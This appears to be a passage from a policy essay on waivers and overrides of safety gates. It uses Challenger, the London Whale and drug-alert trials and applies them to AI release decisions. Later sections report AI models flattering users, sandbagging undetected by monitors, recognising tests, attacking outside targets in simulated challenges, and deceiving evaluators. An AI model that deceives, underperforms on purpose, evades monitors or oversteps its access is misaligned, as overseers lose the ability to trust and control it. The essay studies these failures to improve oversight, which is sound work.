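| Written reason | A report within 60 days | An order put before Parliament | A reason entered in the log | Separate reasons from both people before release |
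| Time limit | While the action is immediately needed | 28 days without Parliament's approval | Often a few hours | 30 days |
| Later review | The NRC | Parliament | Security or privacy staff | Outside reviewers who see the test results |

Anthropic once had a waiver with some of these features. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. The grounds for the waiver were admirably narrow, but Anthropic didn't specify who would make the decision, how long the exception would last or who would review it.

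The clause also didn't help with small problems. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, because its teams were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. The delay seems to have been reasonable, but Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months for all later rounds. A one-off waiver of three days, with a written reason, would have solved the problem without changing the rule. This is a good argument for a modest procedure for minor exceptions as well as a demanding one for emergencies.

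A time limit may be the most valuable feature, because it makes someone defend the exception again. Without one, waivers can go unreviewed for a long time, as the shuttle programme's did. If an AI waiver lapsed after 30 days, the company would have to withdraw the model or show that its safeguards now met the requirement. Customers who knew this might hesitate to build products on the model, which would give the company another reason to finish the safeguards before launch.

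Even with a time limit, later review can miss bad decisions. Most risky launches will end without a disaster, so a reviewer who looks only at the outcome will approve nearly all of them. If a waiver carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, about 98 out of 100 such waivers will look like good decisions a month later. Reviewers should judge the decision on what the signatories knew at the time, which is another reason to make them write it down before the release.

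None of this works for a company that plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them after a permission expires or a review is critical. A company might reasonably allow waivers for a model it runs on its own computers and can switch off, but not for weights that anyone can download.

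## Do people give way when they can override a safeguard?

People who can override a safeguard sometimes give way under pressure, and official inquiries into a few disasters describe in detail how it happened. It is much harder to say how often, because hardly anyone investigates an override that did no harm.

### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings. NASA intended the second as a backup, but in 1982 its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the backup might not work.

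Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. When boosters came back with eroded rings, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In June 1985 engineers inspected a joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in response. Marshall's definition of a constraint barred launches until someone had resolved the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it wouldn't recur.

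Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for all six flights before Challenger's. He told the commission he had waived it for Challenger too. In his view, a constraint required him to present the latest data before each flight and check that the damage was still within past experience. The senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know the constraint existed.

He did have an engineering argument. His team blamed the April damage on a leak test that used too little pressure and could miss a bad seal, so they doubled the pressure. But the test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and hot gas came through the holes. The share of flights with damage or leaks in this type of joint rose from 56% at the old pressure to 88% at the new one.

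Refusing the waivers might not have saved Challenger, because the constraint came from damage to the joint at the booster's nozzle, and the joint that destroyed Challenger was between two sections of the casing. But a refusal would have grounded the shuttle while people were focused on the O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had already warned his managers in a July memo that the same failure could happen in a casing joint and would probably kill people.

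By December, Marshall was asking Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol's Brian Russell drafted a request to close this one, although he and his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was why nobody raised it as an open constraint when NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness.

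Someone more senior might well have granted the same waivers. In August 1985 managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters let the flights continue, though the commission later thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

### The night before the launch

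The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F and hot gas blew past the first ring in two of the casing joints. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that they didn't want to launch below 53°F.

Mulloy disputed their reasoning. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might keep NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol the power to stop the launch.

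Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague again argued against launching, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend a launch.

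The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Lund's explanation is more useful for anyone designing a gate. He said that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. He didn't notice the change until days later. Boisjoly, who opposed the launch throughout, described the same reversal.

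Thiokol could have made a much stronger case with data it already had. In discussing temperature, the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. These included one at 75°F as well as the one at 53°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The pattern is obvious once the undamaged flights are included:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
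| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. This wouldn't have proved that the joint would fail at 26°F, but it would have been hard to dismiss as inconclusive. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

The engineers would clearly have decided differently, since they had recommended against the launch that evening. It is less certain that NASA's leaders would have. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he hadn't known about Thiokol's objections and wouldn't have launched if he had. William Lucas, Marshall's director, also said he would have objected if he had known nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

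This is easy to say after a disaster, and Lucas's own account gives some reason to doubt it. He learned at about five that morning that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F. He didn't tell the officials in charge of the launch, because a Thiokol manager had since signed a statement in favour of going ahead.

### Risk that became routine

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle survived O-ring damage, NASA treated the risk as lower for the next flight and relaxed its standards a little.

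Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent most of a decade studying the accident, concluded instead that it was a mistake rather than misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she recalls that she had expected to find misconduct. But when she examined the three most controversial rule violations attributed to NASA's managers, she found that they had followed NASA's rules in each case.

Her 1996 book made the phrase "normalization of deviance" famous. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the phrase describes how departures from a safety standard become an ordinary part of an organisation's work. NASA engineers would notice a sign of danger, formally record it, study it and accept the risk, and the shuttle would fly. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had accepted before, instead of with the original design, which allowed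 no damage. So the standard slipped a long way without anyone making a decision that seemed reckless at the time.

Vaughan also thinks the commission misunderstood the waivers. A waiver at NASA was a formal procedure, but members of the commission took it to mean that managers had casually set a requirement aside. According to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects Feynman's comparison because both analysis and successful flights had convinced NASA's staff that it was safe to fly.

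Vaughan seems largely right about the months of waivers, but her account is less convincing as a full explanation of the final night. Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch at 26°F as routine, and their managers overruled them within an hour of a customer's complaint. Feynman's point also still holds despite her criticism, because people can sincerely believe that a run of safe flights proves more than it does.

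Her account implies that an AI company can't solve the problem just by giving the override to someone honest and conscientious. Such a person may follow every procedure and still approve a risk that the original standard would have ruled out. Comparing each case with the original standard would help more, as would involving someone who hadn't approved the earlier exceptions. NASA's later technical authority, which took the power to grant waivers away from the managers running the launches, was partly an attempt to do this.

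### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. A London office had built up such large positions that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses in March 2013.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which made the trades, had to stay within limits on several measures of risk. Between January and April 2012 it breached them more than 330 times. Each breach triggered a notice to managers but didn't stop the trading. The managers could reduce the positions, raise the limit or do nothing. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

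One of the measures was value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. Risk managers proposed a temporary limit of $140 million and mentioned that the office had developed a new model that would soon reduce its measured risk. Jamie Dimon, the bank's CEO, approved the higher limit.

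The bank started using the new model at the end of January. The office's value at risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were no safer. JPMorgan's internal investigation later found that staff had run the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

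JPMorgan used almost every kind of override. Managers tolerated breaches, which amounted to a waiver, amended a limit, and changed the risk model. Changing the model was the most dangerous step because it made the breach disappear without anyone having to defend it. The bank had a legitimate reason to consider a new model, since it believed the old one overstated the risk. But the office that wanted to keep trading had developed the replacement, and reviewers were under pressure to approve it quickly.

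Managers also had a better warning. Another of the bank's measures estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager in the office wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". In late March, Ina Drew, who ran the office, finally ordered the traders to stop trading.

An independent overseer might not have stepped in sooner. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received reports of the breaches. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that the regulator's officials told the Senate they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One of them agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag. The regulator had no stake in the trades, so its failure looks more like inattention than giving way to pressure, though breach reports are easier to overlook when there are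 hundreds of them.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

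OpenAI was also under some commercial pressure. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the company had favoured this version partly because people who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Many people enjoy flattery, so choosing a version by how often users return can reward the behaviour that testers should worry about.

Nobody waived a gate, because the update hadn't failed one. But the testers had no authority to stop the launch. They could express doubts, but somebody else decided how much those doubts should count against the figures. The testers might not have stopped the launch even if they could, as "slightly off" is a fairly mild complaint. But a rule that let any of them delay an update for a few days of further testing might have been enough, and the delay would have been a very small burden on OpenAI.

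OpenAI then changed its process in several ways:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it.
- It would block a launch on the strength of human judgment or indirect measurements, even if user trials looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.
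- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release, and would announce even small updates.

The second promise matters most because it addresses the actual mistake. But OpenAI didn't specify who would decide that the testers' concerns were serious enough, so the same people could still weigh them against the same figures. The "blocking" alignment tests that OpenAI introduced for Astra in 2026 are a firmer version of the first promise, though they cover only internal use.

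Developers have documented few later cases in as much detail. The closest parallel is from June 2026, when OpenAI staff responded to suspicious activity by advising that a cybersecurity test didn't need to stop. Shortly afterwards, the company's models broke into Hugging Face. As with Challenger, the staff seem to have wanted proof of danger before they would interrupt the work.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is a more encouraging example. In 2025 the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version after working on the problem. This shows that a developer can take an unwelcome warning seriously, but doing so wasn't especially hard here, because Anthropic could fix the model and still launch it.

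### When continuing was right

On 20 July 1969, as Apollo 11's lander descended towards the Moon, its computer displayed a 1202 alarm. The astronauts didn't know what it meant and asked mission control. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, could have recommended an abort, but within about half a minute he told the flight director that they could continue. The alarm returned several times, a related 1201 alarm appeared once, and he gave the same answer each time. The astronauts landed safely.

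Bales had made the opposite decision in training. Less than two weeks before the launch, instructors set off a 1201 alarm during a simulated landing, and he called for an abort. They told him he was wrong, because the computer had still been doing everything it needed to. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then ordered the team to work out the correct response to every such alarm. Jack Garman, an engineer who advised Bales during the landing, kept a handwritten list of the answers at his desk.

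The two alarms meant the computer had more work than it could finish. Its programmers had designed it to respond by restarting, dropping less important tasks and continuing to guide the lander. Garman and Bales had therefore agreed that it was safe to continue as long as the alarms didn't come too often and the navigation still looked good.

Apollo's controllers didn't know why the computer was overloaded, and engineers traced the cause to a radar only later. But the controllers knew what the alarm implied for the landing, and they had decided in advance what would make them abort. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, put together their reasons for launching Challenger in half an hour, with NASA waiting on the line.

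Another difference is that aborting Apollo 11 close to the Moon would itself have been dangerous, while Challenger was still on the ground. Apollo 11 is therefore good evidence for letting trained people continue past an alarm when stopping carries serious risks, but much weaker evidence for letting a company launch a product early.

Of all these cases, Bales's two decisions come closest to a controlled comparison. He had the same job and faced almost the same alarm both times, presumably under far more pressure during the real landing. Preparation seems to have made the difference, and a controller of any rank who hadn't seen Garman's list might well have aborted.

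### The overrides nobody investigates

These cases are a poor guide to how often people give way. Presidential commissions investigate lost shuttles, not waivers that were followed by safe flights. Apollo 11's alarms are well known only because the landing was famous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies grant 1,000 waivers. In 950 cases the person responsible has good reasons, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1%. In the other 50 they give way to pressure, and the chance is 10%. On average, the sensible waivers would lead to about one disaster and the bad ones to five. Someone who read only the inquiries into those disasters would find that people had given way in about 84% of cases, although they did so in only 5% of all waivers.

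NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and so missed the danger of the cold. Leaving out waivers that led to no problems instead makes overrides look worse than they are.

Many people may also give way without anyone noticing, because most risky decisions turn out fine. Nobody knows how many AI launches went ahead despite a tester's doubts and caused no visible harm.

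Better evidence comes from fields that record every decision. The FDA records when officials overrule their reviewers, but these cases are few and each is unusual. Airlines have much more data. They generally require pilots to abandon a landing if the plane isn't at the right speed and height by a certain point. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reported in 2017 that 3% to 4% of approaches fail this test, and that pilots land anyway in about 97% of those cases.

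The figure shows that skilled professionals, whose own lives are at stake, will routinely override a gate when they are close to their goal and think the gate is too strict. It doesn't show that pilots are reckless, because nearly all of these landings are safe and many pilots consider the criteria unrealistic. An AI company's staff could easily come to feel the same way about a test that seems to block every launch.

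### What can still be inferred

The inquiries can show how people give way, but not how often. Some of their best evidence, including Boisjoly's memo and JPMorgan's emails, was written before anyone knew the outcome, so it is less vulnerable to hindsight than Lucas's testimony.

Repeated waivers are a bad sign even if nothing goes wrong, because someone should either fix the problem that triggered the gate or, if the gate is wrong, openly change it. NASA had done neither by the sixth waiver. A fix can take years, as some of the proposed changes to the shuttle's joints would have, and it may be reasonable to continue in the meantime. But someone other than the person who granted the earlier waivers should make that decision.

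The safe flights that followed the waivers were also weak evidence that the waivers were safe. If each flight had a 10% chance of losing the shuttle, there would still have been about a 53% chance of six safe flights. An AI company that has released three models under the same exception without a disaster has even less evidence that the exception is safe.

The burden of proof matters because the evidence is often inconclusive when someone has to decide. Boisjoly told NASA that he couldn't quantify his concerns, and OpenAI's testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong with GPT-4o. In cases like these, doubters will lose if they have to prove danger, even if everyone is honest, whereas requiring the people who want to go ahead to show safety will usually lead to a delay. This conclusion doesn't depend on counting disasters. Lund and Boisjoly, who had taken opposite sides, agreed that the burden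 of proof had been reversed.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead will cause some unnecessary delays, so it makes most sense where a delay does little harm. Early in the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol had suggested postponing it until noon or the afternoon. An AI company can usually wait a short time too, because a finished model will still work next week.

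## How often are gates wrong, and what does a wrong gate cost?

Nobody knows how often the safety gates on AI models are wrong, but if few models are dangerous, a gate that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies put 1,000 models through a gate and that 50 of them are dangerous. If the gate classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones correctly, it flags 45 dangerous models, misses five, and also flags 95 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are right.

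Letting someone grant waivers would free many safe models, but it could also release more dangerous ones. Suppose one person can grant waivers and has fairly good judgment, releasing 90% of the safe models the gate blocked but only 30% of the dangerous ones. On average, that person releases 85.5 safe models and 13.5 dangerous ones. About 86% of the waivers are correct, but the total number of dangerous models released rises from 5 to 18.5.

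The waivers are worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than 6.3 times as much harm as a wrongful block (85.5 / 13.5 = 6.3). Requiring two people to agree raises that limit by an amount that depends on how independently they judge.

| Who must agree to a waiver | Safe models freed | Dangerous models freed | Waivers pay if a dangerous release costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 85.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 wrongful blocks |
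| Two people who judge independently | 77.0 | 4.1 | 19 wrongful blocks |
| Two people, one of whom copies the other half the time | 81.2 | 8.8 | 9.3 wrongful blocks |
| Two people who always make the same mistakes | 85.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 wrongful blocks |

Even occasional copying removes most of the benefit of a second person, and the nurses who double-checked drugs hardly ever worked independently.

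In the earlier examples, a delay cost $300 million and a launch had a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The launch's expected harm is $5 billion, about 17 times the cost of the delay. Two independent people, but not one, could therefore be trusted with waivers for such models.

If a dangerous release does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, one person deciding alone would have to wrongly release no more than 0.19% of the dangerous models, or about one in 500. It is hard to believe any executive is that reliable. Two independent people could each misjudge up to 4.1% of them, which is still demanding but perhaps achievable.

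The case for waivers also depends on the quality of the gate. If better tests cut the false alarms from 95 to 19, the same person's waivers would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release were less than 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful block. With the original tests, but only five dangerous models among the 1,000, the limit would rise to 66. So waivers make most sense when the gate raises many false alarms and few models are dangerous. These figures don't account for teams preparing less because they expect a waiver, which may also happen.

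### A drug alert that worked too well

The closest thing to an experiment on removing an override comes from medicine. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. Hospital computers usually warn doctors about such combinations but let them prescribe the drugs anyway. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much firmer alert, which they called a "nearly hard stop", on 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres.

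The alert made clinicians much more likely to give up on the drug. After 57.2% of alerts, they did not reorder it within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% under standard practice.

The university's review board nevertheless ended the trial after six months, according to Penn Medicine, because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay itself as a harm.

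The 194 hard-stop alerts led clinicians to abandon about 85 more orders than they would have under standard practice, or roughly 21 risky orders for each dangerous delay. That might be a good trade, but the trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. It is probably best to keep the hard stop and let clinicians get an exception within minutes.

The Philadelphia result is also unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It mentions one other bad side effect, a rise in surgical infections after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery.

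Doctors often override ordinary alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. Clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings that seem unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

Many of these overrides are sensible. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found that primary-care clinicians overrode about 60% of warnings about drug interactions. They judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the clinicians who overrode most often.

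But in the same study, clinicians had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, and the records showed that anyone had done so in only 36% of those cases. An AI company that grants a waiver on condition that it monitors the model closely should expect some of that monitoring not to happen.

Too many false alarms can also make people dismiss the real ones. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) raised this concern in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, their study of a Japanese hospital's system. So if a company's staff override a gate nine times out of ten, the company can't tell from that number alone whether the gate is bad or the staff have stopped paying attention.

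### Stock markets and aircraft

A badly designed gate can cause some of the trouble it is meant to prevent. On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. A 5% move in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The index fell past both limits that day. It did so again on 7 January, within half an hour of the market opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

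The rule gave investors a reason to sell before the halt as the index's loss approached 5%. Once trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, and on 7 January that fall took about two minutes. A falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also frightened investors, so the circuit breaker wasn't the only cause of the selling.

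US exchanges use a similar rule with limits further apart, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the market hit the 7% limit four times but never reached 13%. China probably set its limits too low and too close together for a market that had fallen more than 5% on several days the previous summer. AI developers could face a similar problem if they rush to release a model just before it reaches a threshold that would trigger a long pause.

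Aircraft makers disagree about whether a limit should be hard or soft. In normal flight, the computers on modern Airbus jets won't let a pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, stall the plane or pull hard enough to overstress it. On Boeing's 777, the controls get heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. Airbus's approach lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull back as hard as possible without fear of stalling. Boeing's lets a pilot exceed the designers' limits if an emergency requires it.

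Hard limits are dangerous when the data behind them is wrong. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers reacted as if the plane were about to stall and twice pushed its nose down. At first, the captain's attempt to pull up had no effect. The sudden drops injured more than 100 people.

In 2014 frozen sensors caused a similar dive on a Lufthansa A321, which lost about 4,000 feet. Its crew regained full control by switching off some of the units that supplied the sensor data. So even Airbus's hard limits can be overridden, though the crew has to work out how while the plane is malfunctioning.

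Airbus computers also drop some of the limits automatically if they detect unreliable data. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots then pulled the nose up and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Unlike a plane in flight, an unreleased AI model can usually wait safely, so if a test breaks, the developer should hold the model until the test works again.

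Accident records don't settle which approach is better overall, since modern jets from both makers rarely crash and differ in many other ways.

### Errors in AI tests

At least one important AI alarm, OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber abilities, was right, but OpenAI needed new tests to confirm it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen some of the answers, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently.

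Other alarms are harder to classify as true or false. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. The precaution seems sensible, but nobody can say whether the alarm was true. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 was probably a false alarm, if Anthropic's account is accurate.

Tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect improvements in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If every model gets full marks on a test, the test can't distinguish a model that has barely reached the threshold from one far beyond it. The developer will then raise more false alarms if it treats full marks as a sign of danger, or miss more dangerous models if it decides the test has become too easy.

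Weak elicitation also causes misses. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and it fails if testers use poor tools or the model deliberately underperforms. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this, though the review found many cases of it cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

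That method depends on the model writing down its thinking, and it may already be less reliable. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could deliberately do badly when told to, without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to, but if a later model did, testers would be less likely to notice.

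Models also often recognise that they are being tested. In 50.6% of Apollo Research's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days for the work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it seemed to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500.

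Astra often considered whether these environments were simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, the result is closer to a false alarm. But a model could also behave well in a test because it detects the test, which would produce a miss. The institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

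Monitoring has the same base-rate problem as the worked example. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, every alert at this level so far has been false. Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms when the danger is very rare, so this isn't necessarily a reason to raise the threshold for these alerts.

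Some errors are more mundane. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, The Next Web reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in these filters for eleven months. OpenAI misconfigured a health evaluation of Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after releasing the model. A health benchmark isn't a safety gate, but the same mistake in a biology test could let a dangerous model through.

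### Twice as fast, or not quite

One of the best-documented disputes over an AI threshold is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If the pace of progress doubles, Anthropic would take that as an early warning that AI might soon start improving itself too quickly to control.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered nearly uninformative because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

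Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident about this than before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was more doubtful still. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup of more than twofold "seems plausible".

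METR concluded in November that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If the warning system did miss the crossing, the miss was fairly harmless.

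METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of its team thought the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis estimated 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

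A measurement this uncertain can't support a precise threshold. If Anthropic had to act whenever it couldn't rule out a factor of 2, and the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same, an estimate of about 1.4 would trigger the gate. If it had to act only when confident it had passed 2, the estimate would need to reach about 2.5. Between those figures, whether the gate triggers depends on who bears the burden of proof.

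Expert forecasts didn't help much. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the polls don't measure the company's overall progress.

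Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. His reason for them may be good, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgment about a threshold that Anthropic also applies to itself.

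The measurements are likely to get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

Estimating how often a gate misses dangerous models requires testing it on models known to be dangerous. A tester would have to try about 300 of them, and see the gate catch every one, to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Nobody has 300 models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and it would be reckless to build them for this purpose.

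False alarms are almost as hard to count. A developer usually changes a flagged model or adds safeguards before releasing it, so nobody finds out whether the original would have been safe. If a developer releases a model and no harm follows, this doesn't prove the model was safe, since perhaps nobody tried to misuse it.

Testing one model many times provides limited assurance. In 20,000 of Apollo's runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra never falsified any. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million similar tasks. Some real tasks will also differ from those tested, and the next model may behave differently.

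Some evidence about a model's safety only becomes available after release. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company can get some of this evidence more safely by releasing a model to a small group first, though a few careful testers won't try everything that millions of users will.

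Researchers can also plant a harmless version of the problem and see whether testers find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained some models to hide their abilities, and a separate team couldn't reliably identify them. Experiments like this can measure a miss rate, but only for the kinds of deception that researchers thought to plant.

### What can be undone

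A company can end a wrongful delay, but the delay may still do lasting harm, for instance if attackers exploit a flaw that the model would have helped someone repair. Similarly, withdrawing a dangerous model can't undo an attack that the model has already made possible.

The wrongful blocks seen so far have probably been short. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If a wrongful block does about the same harm each week, a two-week block does 1/26 as much harm as a year-long one. The harm from a dangerous release stays the same, so waivers are much harder to justify when blocks are short.

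This makes quick retesting an attractive alternative to a waiver. In the worked example, if a different test cleared 90% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the dangerous models, it would clear 85.5 safe models and 4.5 dangerous ones, as good a ratio as two independent people achieve. The new test has to use different methods, because one with the same weaknesses as the original will repeat its mistakes.

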